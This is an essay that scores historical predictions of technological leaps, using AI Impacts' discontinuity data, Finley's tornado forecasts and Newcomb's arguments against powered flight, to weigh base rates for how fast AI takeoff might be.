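# The track record of predicted technological leaps, and what it implies for forecasts of AI takeoff

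## What a discontinuity claim says and how to score it

A technological discontinuity is progress on a stated measure that arrives far earlier than the past trend implied. A discontinuity claim is a prediction that such a leap will or will not happen. Experts have made these claims about many technologies, including flying machines, atomic energy and machine translation, and have erred in both directions. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that the first successful flyer would "carry nothing heavier than an insect", but the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The linguist Leon Dostert, quoted in IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), said that machine translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might well be a fact within five years, perhaps three, but it took far longer.

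A dispute over artificial intelligence has revived interest in such predictions. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff will last and whether progress during it will be smooth or involve a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that these are separate disagreements, since progress could be extremely fast and still follow one accelerating curve without a break. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* predicts a series of dated milestones, including an AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher in November 2027 and one much better than the best human at every cognitive task in April 2028, with a range for the latter from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

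There are no past AI takeoffs to study, so researchers look to other technologies for a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For this purpose, the research group AI Impacts collected historical trends in areas ranging from ship size to explosives in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The frequency of past leaps gives a starting estimate, which evidence specific to AI can then raise or lower. One can also take the reasons people give for expecting a jump in AI and check whether leaps occurred in past cases where similar reasons applied. The answer matters for preparation because a takeoff that came as one large jump would probably surprise people more and shift more power at once.

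Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would break with all earlier patterns of growth. If he is right, a base rate drawn from bridges and aeroplanes is little help in forecasting AI. But his argument is itself a discontinuity claim, and people have supported earlier ones with similar reasons.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim has five parts: a measure, the past trend on that measure, the size of the leap, a date and a reason. An engineer in 1955 could have predicted that the airspeed record, which had been rising by about 16 miles an hour each year, would rise by 300 within two years because new engines and thinner wings made sustained supersonic flight possible. Anyone could have checked that prediction in 1957, and it would have done well. AI Impacts counts the record that the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft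 set in 1956 as a leap equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. A denial needs the same parts, but it gives the size of the leap it rules out.

Most real predictions lack a date or a clear measure. Newcomb gave a careful reason, that a machine's weight grows faster than its wing area as it gets bigger, but he gave no date and made an exception for the discovery of a new metal or a new force. Dostert gave a date but didn't say which areas of a language were important or how good the translation had to be. An undated prediction that something will happen can be confirmed but never refuted, and the reverse is true of a prediction that it will never happen.

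Luke Muehlhauser tried to assess old long-range forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that they were often vague. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. But a 1964 forecast promised "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be, so it can't be scored. Another 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

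Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely say how confident they are. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Forecasts also usually lack a baseline to show how hard the prediction was. The natural baseline for a discontinuity claim is the old trend, which is another reason to state that trend.

Even precise forecasts do not always get scored. Carie Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from documents that Open Philanthropy had selected partly for their analytical rigour. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but the analysts could verify only 435 because they lacked time and trustworthy data about what had happened. The study accepted dates that were off by up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year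 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Under that rule, Dostert's five-year forecast would have had until the middle of 1960 to come true.

When a prediction is loosely worded, its score depends heavily on who marks it. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, but Dan Luu marked the same list in *Futurist predictions* and got 7%. Luu blames much of this on generous rounding of facts in the forecaster's favour. That is surely part of the explanation, but such a wide gap also suggests that many of the predictions could be read in more than one way.

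### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts converts every leap into years, because a ship's tonnage and an aircraft's speed have no common unit. The size of a leap is the time the old trend would have needed to make the same gain, minus the time the gain actually took. In the worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure has been rising by 2 a year, and its last known value is 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800.

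Years ahead = (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 100 − 5 = 95

The gain is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the leap is 100 − 5 = 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time avoids counting catch-up after a delay as a leap. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, the formula gives zero.

The result depends on which kind of curve one fits to the past trend. Suppose, to extend the example, that the measure was 300 a century and a half before it reached 600. A straight line through those two points rises by 2 a year, so it takes 100 years to go from 600 to 800. An exponential curve through the same points doubles every 150 years and makes that rise in 150 × log₂(4/3), or about 62 years. A hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, takes 37.5 years.

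| Reading of the past trend | Years from 600 to 800 on that trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 95 |
| Exponential | about 62 | about 57 |
| Hyperbolic | 37.5 | 32.5 |

Two data points are not enough to choose between these readings, and in real cases the gap between them can be much larger. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expected ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one expected them to follow the hyperbola that the earlier sizes happen to fit. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly show another pattern, and leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases. This convention is sensible, but it is still a choice, and a person who predicts "a huge leap" without describing the trend has not specified the leap's size.

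AI Impacts records any leap of more than ten years, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It also calls a leap robust if the earlier trend is clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. When the earlier data are few or scattered, a new point will often land far from any line drawn through them. Researchers judge robustness by eye, so two careful people could disagree about particular cases.

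### Faster growth and wider use

A leap differs from a change of growth rate, which is a lasting speed-up or slowdown in a trend. If the measure that stood at 600 and rose by 2 a year starts rising by 10 a year instead, it reaches 610 after one year. It has made five years of progress at the old rate in one year, which puts it only four years ahead of the trend. No later annual step gets further ahead, because the trend now includes the faster years, so the record shows no leap. Yet after twenty years the measure has reached 800, and anyone who kept extending the old line would not have expected that for another 80 years. Land speed records did something similar when jet-propelled cars arrived. AI Impacts found that growth went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, but no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones.

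So a person can be right that no leap is coming and still be quite wrong about the future. The spacing of the data also affects whether a speed-up counts as a leap. If someone had checked the faster-growing measure only once, after five years, it would have stood at 650, which is 25 years of progress at the old rate. The same steady speed-up would then have counted as a leap of 20 years.

Disputes also arise because the two sides have different measures in mind. Most often they confuse capability, which is what a technology can do under good conditions, with deployment, which is its reliable and affordable use at scale. For the cotton gin, a machine that strips the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists both the amount of cotton a gin could clean per minute in a perfect laboratory and the amount its users cleaned per day, along with the cost of the product and several other measures. A new gin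 might improve greatly on one measure and barely at all on the rest. Mullins had to make the same distinction when scoring forecasts about flying cars. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, since engineers had built some by then, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not.

Dostert's forecast went wrong partly at this point. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with 250 words and six grammar rules that nonetheless raised hopes of high-quality translation in the near future. The public took a capability shown on a small selection of sentences as a promise about deployment.

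### The four outcomes

Once a claim is fully specified, it can turn out in four ways. The forecaster may predict a leap that happens, predict one that doesn't, deny one that then happens, as Newcomb did, or correctly deny one. A fair record has to count all four, and a set of nineteenth-century weather forecasts shows what goes wrong when it doesn't.

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts, twice a day, for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the results:

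| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. A critic pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. That strategy would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley predicted. When an event is rare, overall accuracy depends mostly on correctly predicting that it won't happen.

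Large technological leaps are also rare, at least in any given year, so a sceptic who denies every one of them will be right most of the time. It is more informative to measure what share of the predicted leaps happened (28 of 100 for Finley's tornadoes) and what share of the leaps that happened had been predicted (28 of 51). How to weigh false alarms against misses depends on how much harm each would do. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that a general stopped the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed that such a prediction did more harm than the tornado.

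Nobody has a table like Finley's for technology. The hardest box to fill is the one for leaps that experts correctly predicted would not happen, because few people write down that they expect nothing unusual, and even fewer quote such predictions later.

### Why remembered predictions mislead

People tend to quote striking predictions. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few prescient forecasts, while those who think it is hopeless list a few disasters. Conversable Economist's *Technological pessimism and too good to check quotations* (2012) highlights a passage in which the economist Robert J. Gordon offered "four classic examples" of pessimism about innovation that proved wildly wrong. Because these examples were chosen for being wrong, they cannot show how often pessimists are wrong.

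Some famous failed predictions may never have been made. According to a much-repeated story, a nineteenth-century head of the US Patent Office wanted to close it because everything that could be invented already had been. Garson O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that many researchers have looked into the story and none has found significant evidence for it.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, and those who do predict them tend to overreact to whatever signal they see. Someone who predicted a leap in each of fifty technologies, when only one leapt, would be remembered for the one correct prediction despite the forty-nine wrong ones. Denrell and Fang base the argument on a formal model,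 and they found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* extends the warning to people who foresaw a very successful technology, though the field data concern economic forecasts.

The remedy is to choose the predictions before looking at how they turned out. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked a research firm to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers who were not famous for having been right. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) used a single book from 1967, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts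 good and timely. This is a fairer test than a collection of anecdotes. But Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, so their forecasts can fill only two of the four boxes, and we can't use them to judge how reliable experts are when they say that something will not happen.

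## How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts searched for historical leaps in technology and found many. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo did most of the work between 2015 and 2020. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered $50 to $500 for a strong historical example. They collected around ninety suggestions. AI Impacts then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a leap and had easily available data, leaving out contrived ones such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It left around fifty suggestions unexamined or only partly examined.

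The final set had 38 trends in about 21 areas. In these, AI Impacts counted 88 leaps of more than ten years, 39 of them longer than a century. It judged 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 of those were longer than a century. Ten events produced those 14, because a single event can be a leap on several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each of the ten.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead |
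|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
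| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Suspension bridges are the simplest case. The record span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). Two years later, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over 130 years at the old pace.

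### Two rates from the same data

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust leap. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a leap in any given year. Yet these leaps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

To see how both figures can be true, suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for 860 years and then gains 140 units in a single year. The leap happened in one year out of 861, or about 0.1% of them, but it accounts for 140 of the 1,000 units gained, or 14%.

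Someone could cite the 0.1% yearly rate to argue that a sudden jump in AI is unlikely, or the 14% to warn of one, but the two figures apply to different questions. The yearly rate implies about a 1% chance of a leap in the next ten years. The 14% is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will pass some particular level of ability in a leap, whenever that happens, which is mostly what debates about takeoff are about.

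Neither figure describes technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that it suspected of containing leaps. It calls its results a loose upper bound at best, though the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed leaps outside that period. The yearly rate also depends on the method of averaging. It is 0.1% if each trend gets equal weight, but about 0.02% if all the years of all the trends are pooled, largely because a few trends include thousands of years with poor records.

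### Steady progress that arrives all at once

Four of the ten events were faster ways to get something across the Atlantic. Two of these, the 1919 flight and the 1957 missile, show how a leap can come from steady progress.

Ships held the Atlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, compared with the record of about 26 knots that passenger liners had reached by 1909. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the flight's speed 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

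Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years before they affected the Atlantic record. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the best liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have kept that up across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing was about 1,600 miles. Once aeroplanes could fly that far, all of their gains in speed entered the record in one day.

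Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump in the Atlantic speed record. The trend in range gives a rough date for the first crossing, and the trend in speed gives the aeroplane's speed at that date. The Atlantic record alone showed some eighty years of small improvements by ships and no sign of a coming jump.

The missile was easier to forecast, because physics ties a ballistic missile's range to its speed. Such a missile coasts unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, has a range of

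range = 2v² ÷ g

where v is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, v must be about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the Atlantic record at the time was the Lockheed Constellation, which had managed 288 knots in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first intercontinental missile would have escaped being a leap of a century only if it had travelled at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. So, given how slowly aircraft were improving, any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean at all had to be a large leap.

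The Soviet R-7 missile made its first successful test flight in August 1957. AI Impacts is unsure of its exact speed but estimates about 10,000 knots, which would put it about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. The missile cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

Grace notes that the leap depended on rockets improving faster than aeroplanes. If the two had improved at the same rate, aeroplanes would already have been flying at missile speeds when the first intercontinental missile flew. But someone who saw rockets catching up could have predicted a jump once rockets were fast enough to reach another continent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US Air Force leaders in the 1940s saw the potential of intercontinental missiles, although they maintained that missiles would supplement aeroplanes and not replace them.

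It is easier to pick the right trends in hindsight, though. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere studies the time needed to travel round the world and observes that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the speed of ships. A forecaster has to know which new technology to follow before it is useful for the task.

The 1919 transatlantic flight was a leap in capability, but deployment took another three decades. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, companies began to abandon transatlantic liner services only in the 1950s.

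### Where the leaps were

Leaps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. A feature here means something desirable that falls well short of the product's whole purpose. The 16 feature trends averaged 4.6 leaps of over ten years, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job overall, and they had two leaps in total, neither longer than a century.

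One likely reason is that engineers can improve a single feature by sacrificing the rest. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells 42 kilometres up. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The first transatlantic telegraph was similarly limited. It was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any text longer than about 1,400 words.

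The pattern could partly reflect how AI Impacts chose its trends. Features are easier to measure than overall performance, so people may notice leaps in them more easily.

Leaps also tended to come with changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a leap. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking, and it may also partly reflect the spacing of the records. If the link is real, a leap is a warning that more fast progress may follow. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) examines how to detect trends whose growth rate is itself accelerating, and allows that such episodes may coincide with leaps.

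Even when faster growth follows a leap, it may not last. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship, the *Great Eastern*, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat, but its lead over the trend shrinks from centuries to about a decade if one fits a hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lacked long-term data on civilian ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The hyperbola fitted to those warships reaches infinite size in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead of it.

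Whichever curve is right, the ship was a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, and its owners never filled its holds. No one built a longer ship until 1899. Brunel had shown that a determined engineer could build far ahead of the trend, but there was little demand for the ship.

The superconductor leap of 1987 was the start of something. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance at all below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986 researchers raised the highest such temperature from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30. Physicists understood the leading theory, which dates from 1957, to rule out superconductivity much above that. But the researchers Bednorz and Müller turned from metal alloys to ceramics containing oxygen, and in 1986 they found one that superconducted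 at 35 kelvin. The next year a related ceramic reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year, so the size of the leap is

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Progress then continued at 5.7 kelvin a year, and by 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin. The 1986 discovery was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace doesn't count it as robust. It was still the more useful warning, because a rise of a few degrees had broken a supposed limit, so the limit was no longer a reason to expect slow progress. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the gain would have missed this.

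### Disputes over the count

Many of the 88 leaps are doubtful. Columbus's second voyage counts as 1,465 years ahead of the trend because it was quicker than his first, when he did not know the route. Two early cotton gins appear more than a thousand years ahead, perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines before them. The robustness test removes such cases. Grace would not be surprised if further work changed one or two entries in the list of ten, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

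Sempere thinks the test also excludes real leaps, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing in Europe. AI Impacts doesn't count that fall as robust because, according to Grace, prices seem to have fallen about as far not long before, when paper replaced parchment, and the data are too uncertain to settle the matter. Her caution seems justified, but it means that a leap in a poorly documented period has little chance of making the list.

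In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about leaps, read up on each and quickly judged whether it had leapt. He decided 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the leaps big, or 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust leap, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

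An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two studies measure different things. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that contained a large robust leap, whereas Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that are promising candidates. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list and found large robust leaps in three. Three-eighths of 24% is 9%, so the two studies agree fairly well, though eight cases is a very small sample. The researcher added that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are so broad that one would expect a leap somewhere in them. The chance for any one technology within such a field would be lower.

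Sempere's yearly rates depend heavily on when a technology is taken to begin. Counting from each technology's first mention, the first big leap took an average of 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. But people had dreamed of flying for millennia before they made serious progress. When Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's birth if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year for technologies that leapt at all. For AI, he raised his overall estimate of the chance of a large robust leap to 30%, but admitted that he had no principled method for doing so.

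His judgements are also more subjective than a calculation from data. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) lists aviation as a big leap on the grounds that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". AI Impacts measured airspeed records from 1903 onwards and found no leap until 1956. These results are compatible because Sempere was considering the arrival of powered flight, not later increases in aircraft speed.

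One commenter on Sempere's post thinks the question is almost useless because, with enough hindsight and enough variables, someone can find a smooth line behind almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as large European ships were for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained leaps away. He counted radar as a leap, despite its several versions during the Second World War, because it improved fast enough to make German submarines much less effective. The commenter is right that a smooth graph doesn't mean people will be ready, but the missile case suggests that graphs are still useful, since the people who watched the right ones had a chance to prepare.

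### Google DeepMind's use of the base rate

Google DeepMind relies on this history in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. The company assumes that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If it does, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and extrapolate to the next, without preparing for arbitrarily powerful AI in advance. The plan allows for occasional surprises, as long as they are not too large and affect only narrow skills.

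Part of DeepMind's case is that large leaps have been rare in other technologies. This agrees with AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which calls the default chance of a particular leap "quite low". DeepMind adds that leaps should be rare where people are trying hard to make progress, because research on a valuable goal splits into many smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, the unsolved ones hold back progress. If they are alternative routes to the goal, slower progress on the others dilutes sudden gains on one.

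There is little historical evidence for that reason. Grace lists how effort affects leaps among the questions that AI Impacts had not answered. The record for crossing the Atlantic is weak evidence in DeepMind's favour, because progress was more gradual while liners competed for the Blue Riband than in the age of flight, when fewer people cared about the record. The scarcity of leaps in overall performance is probably stronger evidence for DeepMind's view. General ability is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, and AI Impacts found no leap of over ten years in the two AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition.

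AI Impacts also looked for leaps over time, whereas DeepMind assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs and accepts that it could speed up drastically over time. Some past leaps, such as nuclear weapons, came with a surge of spending and might look smaller if progress were plotted against money instead of time. The Atlantic flight would probably still be a leap, because steady investment in aeroplanes had no effect on the record until they could cross the ocean.

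DeepMind regards thresholds as the most compelling argument for a future jump, but expects their effect to be small because other fields also have thresholds and leaps are still rare. The flight and missile cases suggest examining each threshold individually. In those cases, crossing the threshold caused a leap because the new technology was already far better than the old one on the relevant measure, or had to be far better to cross it. When a threshold in AI is known in advance, forecasters can check whether the same is true.

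Measuring leaps in years is also a problem for AI, because computing power grows so fast that even a huge increase can equal only a few years of progress. DeepMind cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a ten-year leap would require a millionfold increase. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret American project costing $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of the time, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI Impacts would not have recorded that as a leap of any kind.

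## Powered flight and the argument from impossibility

When someone claims to have proved that a technology won't work, base rates can't settle the question, because a sound proof would make the frequency of leaps elsewhere irrelevant. Simon Newcomb thought he had something close to such a proof against flying machines. The scaling law behind his argument is correct and still constrains aircraft design, but it doesn't support his conclusion.

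### Newcomb's argument

In 1901 Newcomb imagined two flying machines of identical shape, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger machine weighs eight times as much, because weight grows with the cube of the dimensions, but it has only four times the wing area, which grows with the square, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that small machines have the advantage and that a watchmaker would build the first successful one. He saw the same law in animals, since most fliers are insects and the largest he named, the condor, reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal.

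He thought only a new metal or a new force could make powered flight possible. A sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs a little over a ton, but no metal that thin is stiff. The Wright brothers made their wings stiff by placing one cloth-covered wing above the other and connecting them with a frame of struts and wires.

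Joseph LeConte, a professor of natural history at the University of California, had published a related argument in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. He wrote that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, and that an animal is a more effective machine than any people can build. He concluded that a flying machine could not fly, because it would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds with its fuel and engineer. LeConte revised his position in 1894, seven years before Newcomb's article.

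### Speed, power and shape

Newcomb mentioned speed in his article but left it out when he compared the two machines. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. The doubled machine has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, so v² must double, which means that v must rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

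| | Original machine | Doubled, at the same speed | Doubled, at 1.41 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Wing area | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lift | 1 | 4 | 8 |

For flying machines of the same shape, the speed needed to fly grows only as the sixth root of the weight. The Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at roughly 30 miles an hour. A copy weighing one gram, as some insects do, would have to fly at about 3.6 miles an hour. The full-size machine was 340,000 times as heavy as that copy but had to fly only about eight times as fast.

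Octave Chanute, an engineer who collected and compared earlier experimenters' results, had already described this trade-off between wing area and speed in the *Conclusion* to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). A duck has about an eighth of a swallow's wing area per pound of body weight. Chanute calculated that the swallow must fly at 23 miles an hour to stay up and the duck at 66, as the v² in the equation implies.

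The extra speed does require more power. If the doubled machine keeps the same shape and angle, its drag rises eightfold along with its weight. Power is drag times speed, so the machine needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine of twice the dimensions would give less than eight times the power. The argument is therefore partly right, because repeatedly enlarging a design without otherwise changing it will eventually leave it short of power.

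But the size at which that happens depends on how much power an engine produces for its weight, which engineers could measure. Chanute found that the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8. Chanute estimated that a fixed-wing machine carrying one man could support 100 pounds per horsepower, with up to 50 of those pounds for the engine, fuel and other supplies. Maxim's engine weighed about a sixth of that. Chanute warned that his estimates were untested, but they were available to Newcomb seven years before he wrote, and nothing in them implied that a machine had to be insect-sized.

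In an essay written after Samuel Langley's flying machine crashed in October 1903 and included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb granted that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He objected instead that the pilot could never stop, because a machine that slowed down would fall as "a dead mass". Yet Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had landed gliders in the 1890s, and the Wrights had made nearly a thousand glides in 1902.

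The essay also draws a conclusion about all flying machines from a law that covers only some of them. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could escape the law by changing the design as it grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". He allowed that ten thousand machines, each able to carry a button, might together lift a man if someone found a way to combine them. But he concluded that it was as certain as any physical fact could be that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air.

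Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. Their proof covers every ruler-and-compass construction because the rules of the problem specify which steps are allowed. Nobody had a comparable list of all the ways to build a flying machine. Physicists also lacked a complete list of possible superconductors, and researchers exceeded the supposed temperature limit when they tried a different class of material.

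### What birds proved

Birds were an existence proof of heavier-than-air flight, a working example showing that it was physically possible with ordinary matter and modest power. Newcomb replied that the bird "does not prove that man can fly", because a machine must carry a pilot as dead weight and has no muscles or nerves. He was strictly right, but by the same standard the condor doesn't prove that nothing larger can fly, yet both he and LeConte treated the largest birds as evidence of a limit.

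LeConte's argument also conflates two meanings of "effective", using power efficiently and producing a lot of power per pound. Birds did use power more efficiently than machines. Langley, an astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, reported that his models needed much more power than birds and carried much less weight for the same wing area. But engines could make up for this by producing more power per pound. Chanute estimated that a bird in ordinary flight produces one horsepower for every 20 pounds of muscle. The petrol engine in Langley's full-sized machine weighed 125 pounds and produced 53 horsepower, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*. That is one horsepower for every 2.4 pounds, about eight times as much power per pound as the muscle.

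The New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first failure and 69 days before the Wrights flew. It supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to make a good flier from a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand from one with no wings. On that basis, mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build a working flying machine.

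The figures were surely half a joke, but the reasoning behind them was serious. It was also backwards, because an engineer can discard a bad wing in an afternoon, while evolution has to wait a generation to try a change. An existence proof, such as a bird or, in later arguments about AI, a human brain, does not show whether engineers will match it soon or much later.

The editorial made a better point about workmanship. No workshop builds a machine exactly as the mathematician drew it, and the writer thought a flying machine would tolerate almost no error. This was a fair worry about a machine that had to balance itself, but it mattered less when a pilot could correct the balance in the air.

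### Langley and the other optimists

Langley had flown unmanned, steam-powered models over the Potomac River in 1896. The next year he announced in *McClure's*, which later published Newcomb's article, that he had demonstrated mechanical flight and would leave its commercial development to others. He wrote that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened" (reproduced in Library of America, 2013).

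He then took on the full-sized machine himself. The War Department gave him $50,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His assistant Charles Manly tried to fly it from the roof of a houseboat on 7 October 1903, but it slid into the river. At the second attempt, on 8 December, the rear wings folded and the tail crumpled as the machine left the catapult, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*. Accounts of the first failure differ. The Air Force museum says the machine probably snagged on the catapult, while Smithsonian Magazine quotes an explanation that the structure, which had worked on a small model, could not hold itself together at four times the size. If that is right, one of the optimists did fail because of the square-cube law. The law also applies to strength, since doubling a beam's dimensions gives it four times the cross-section but eight times the weight to support.

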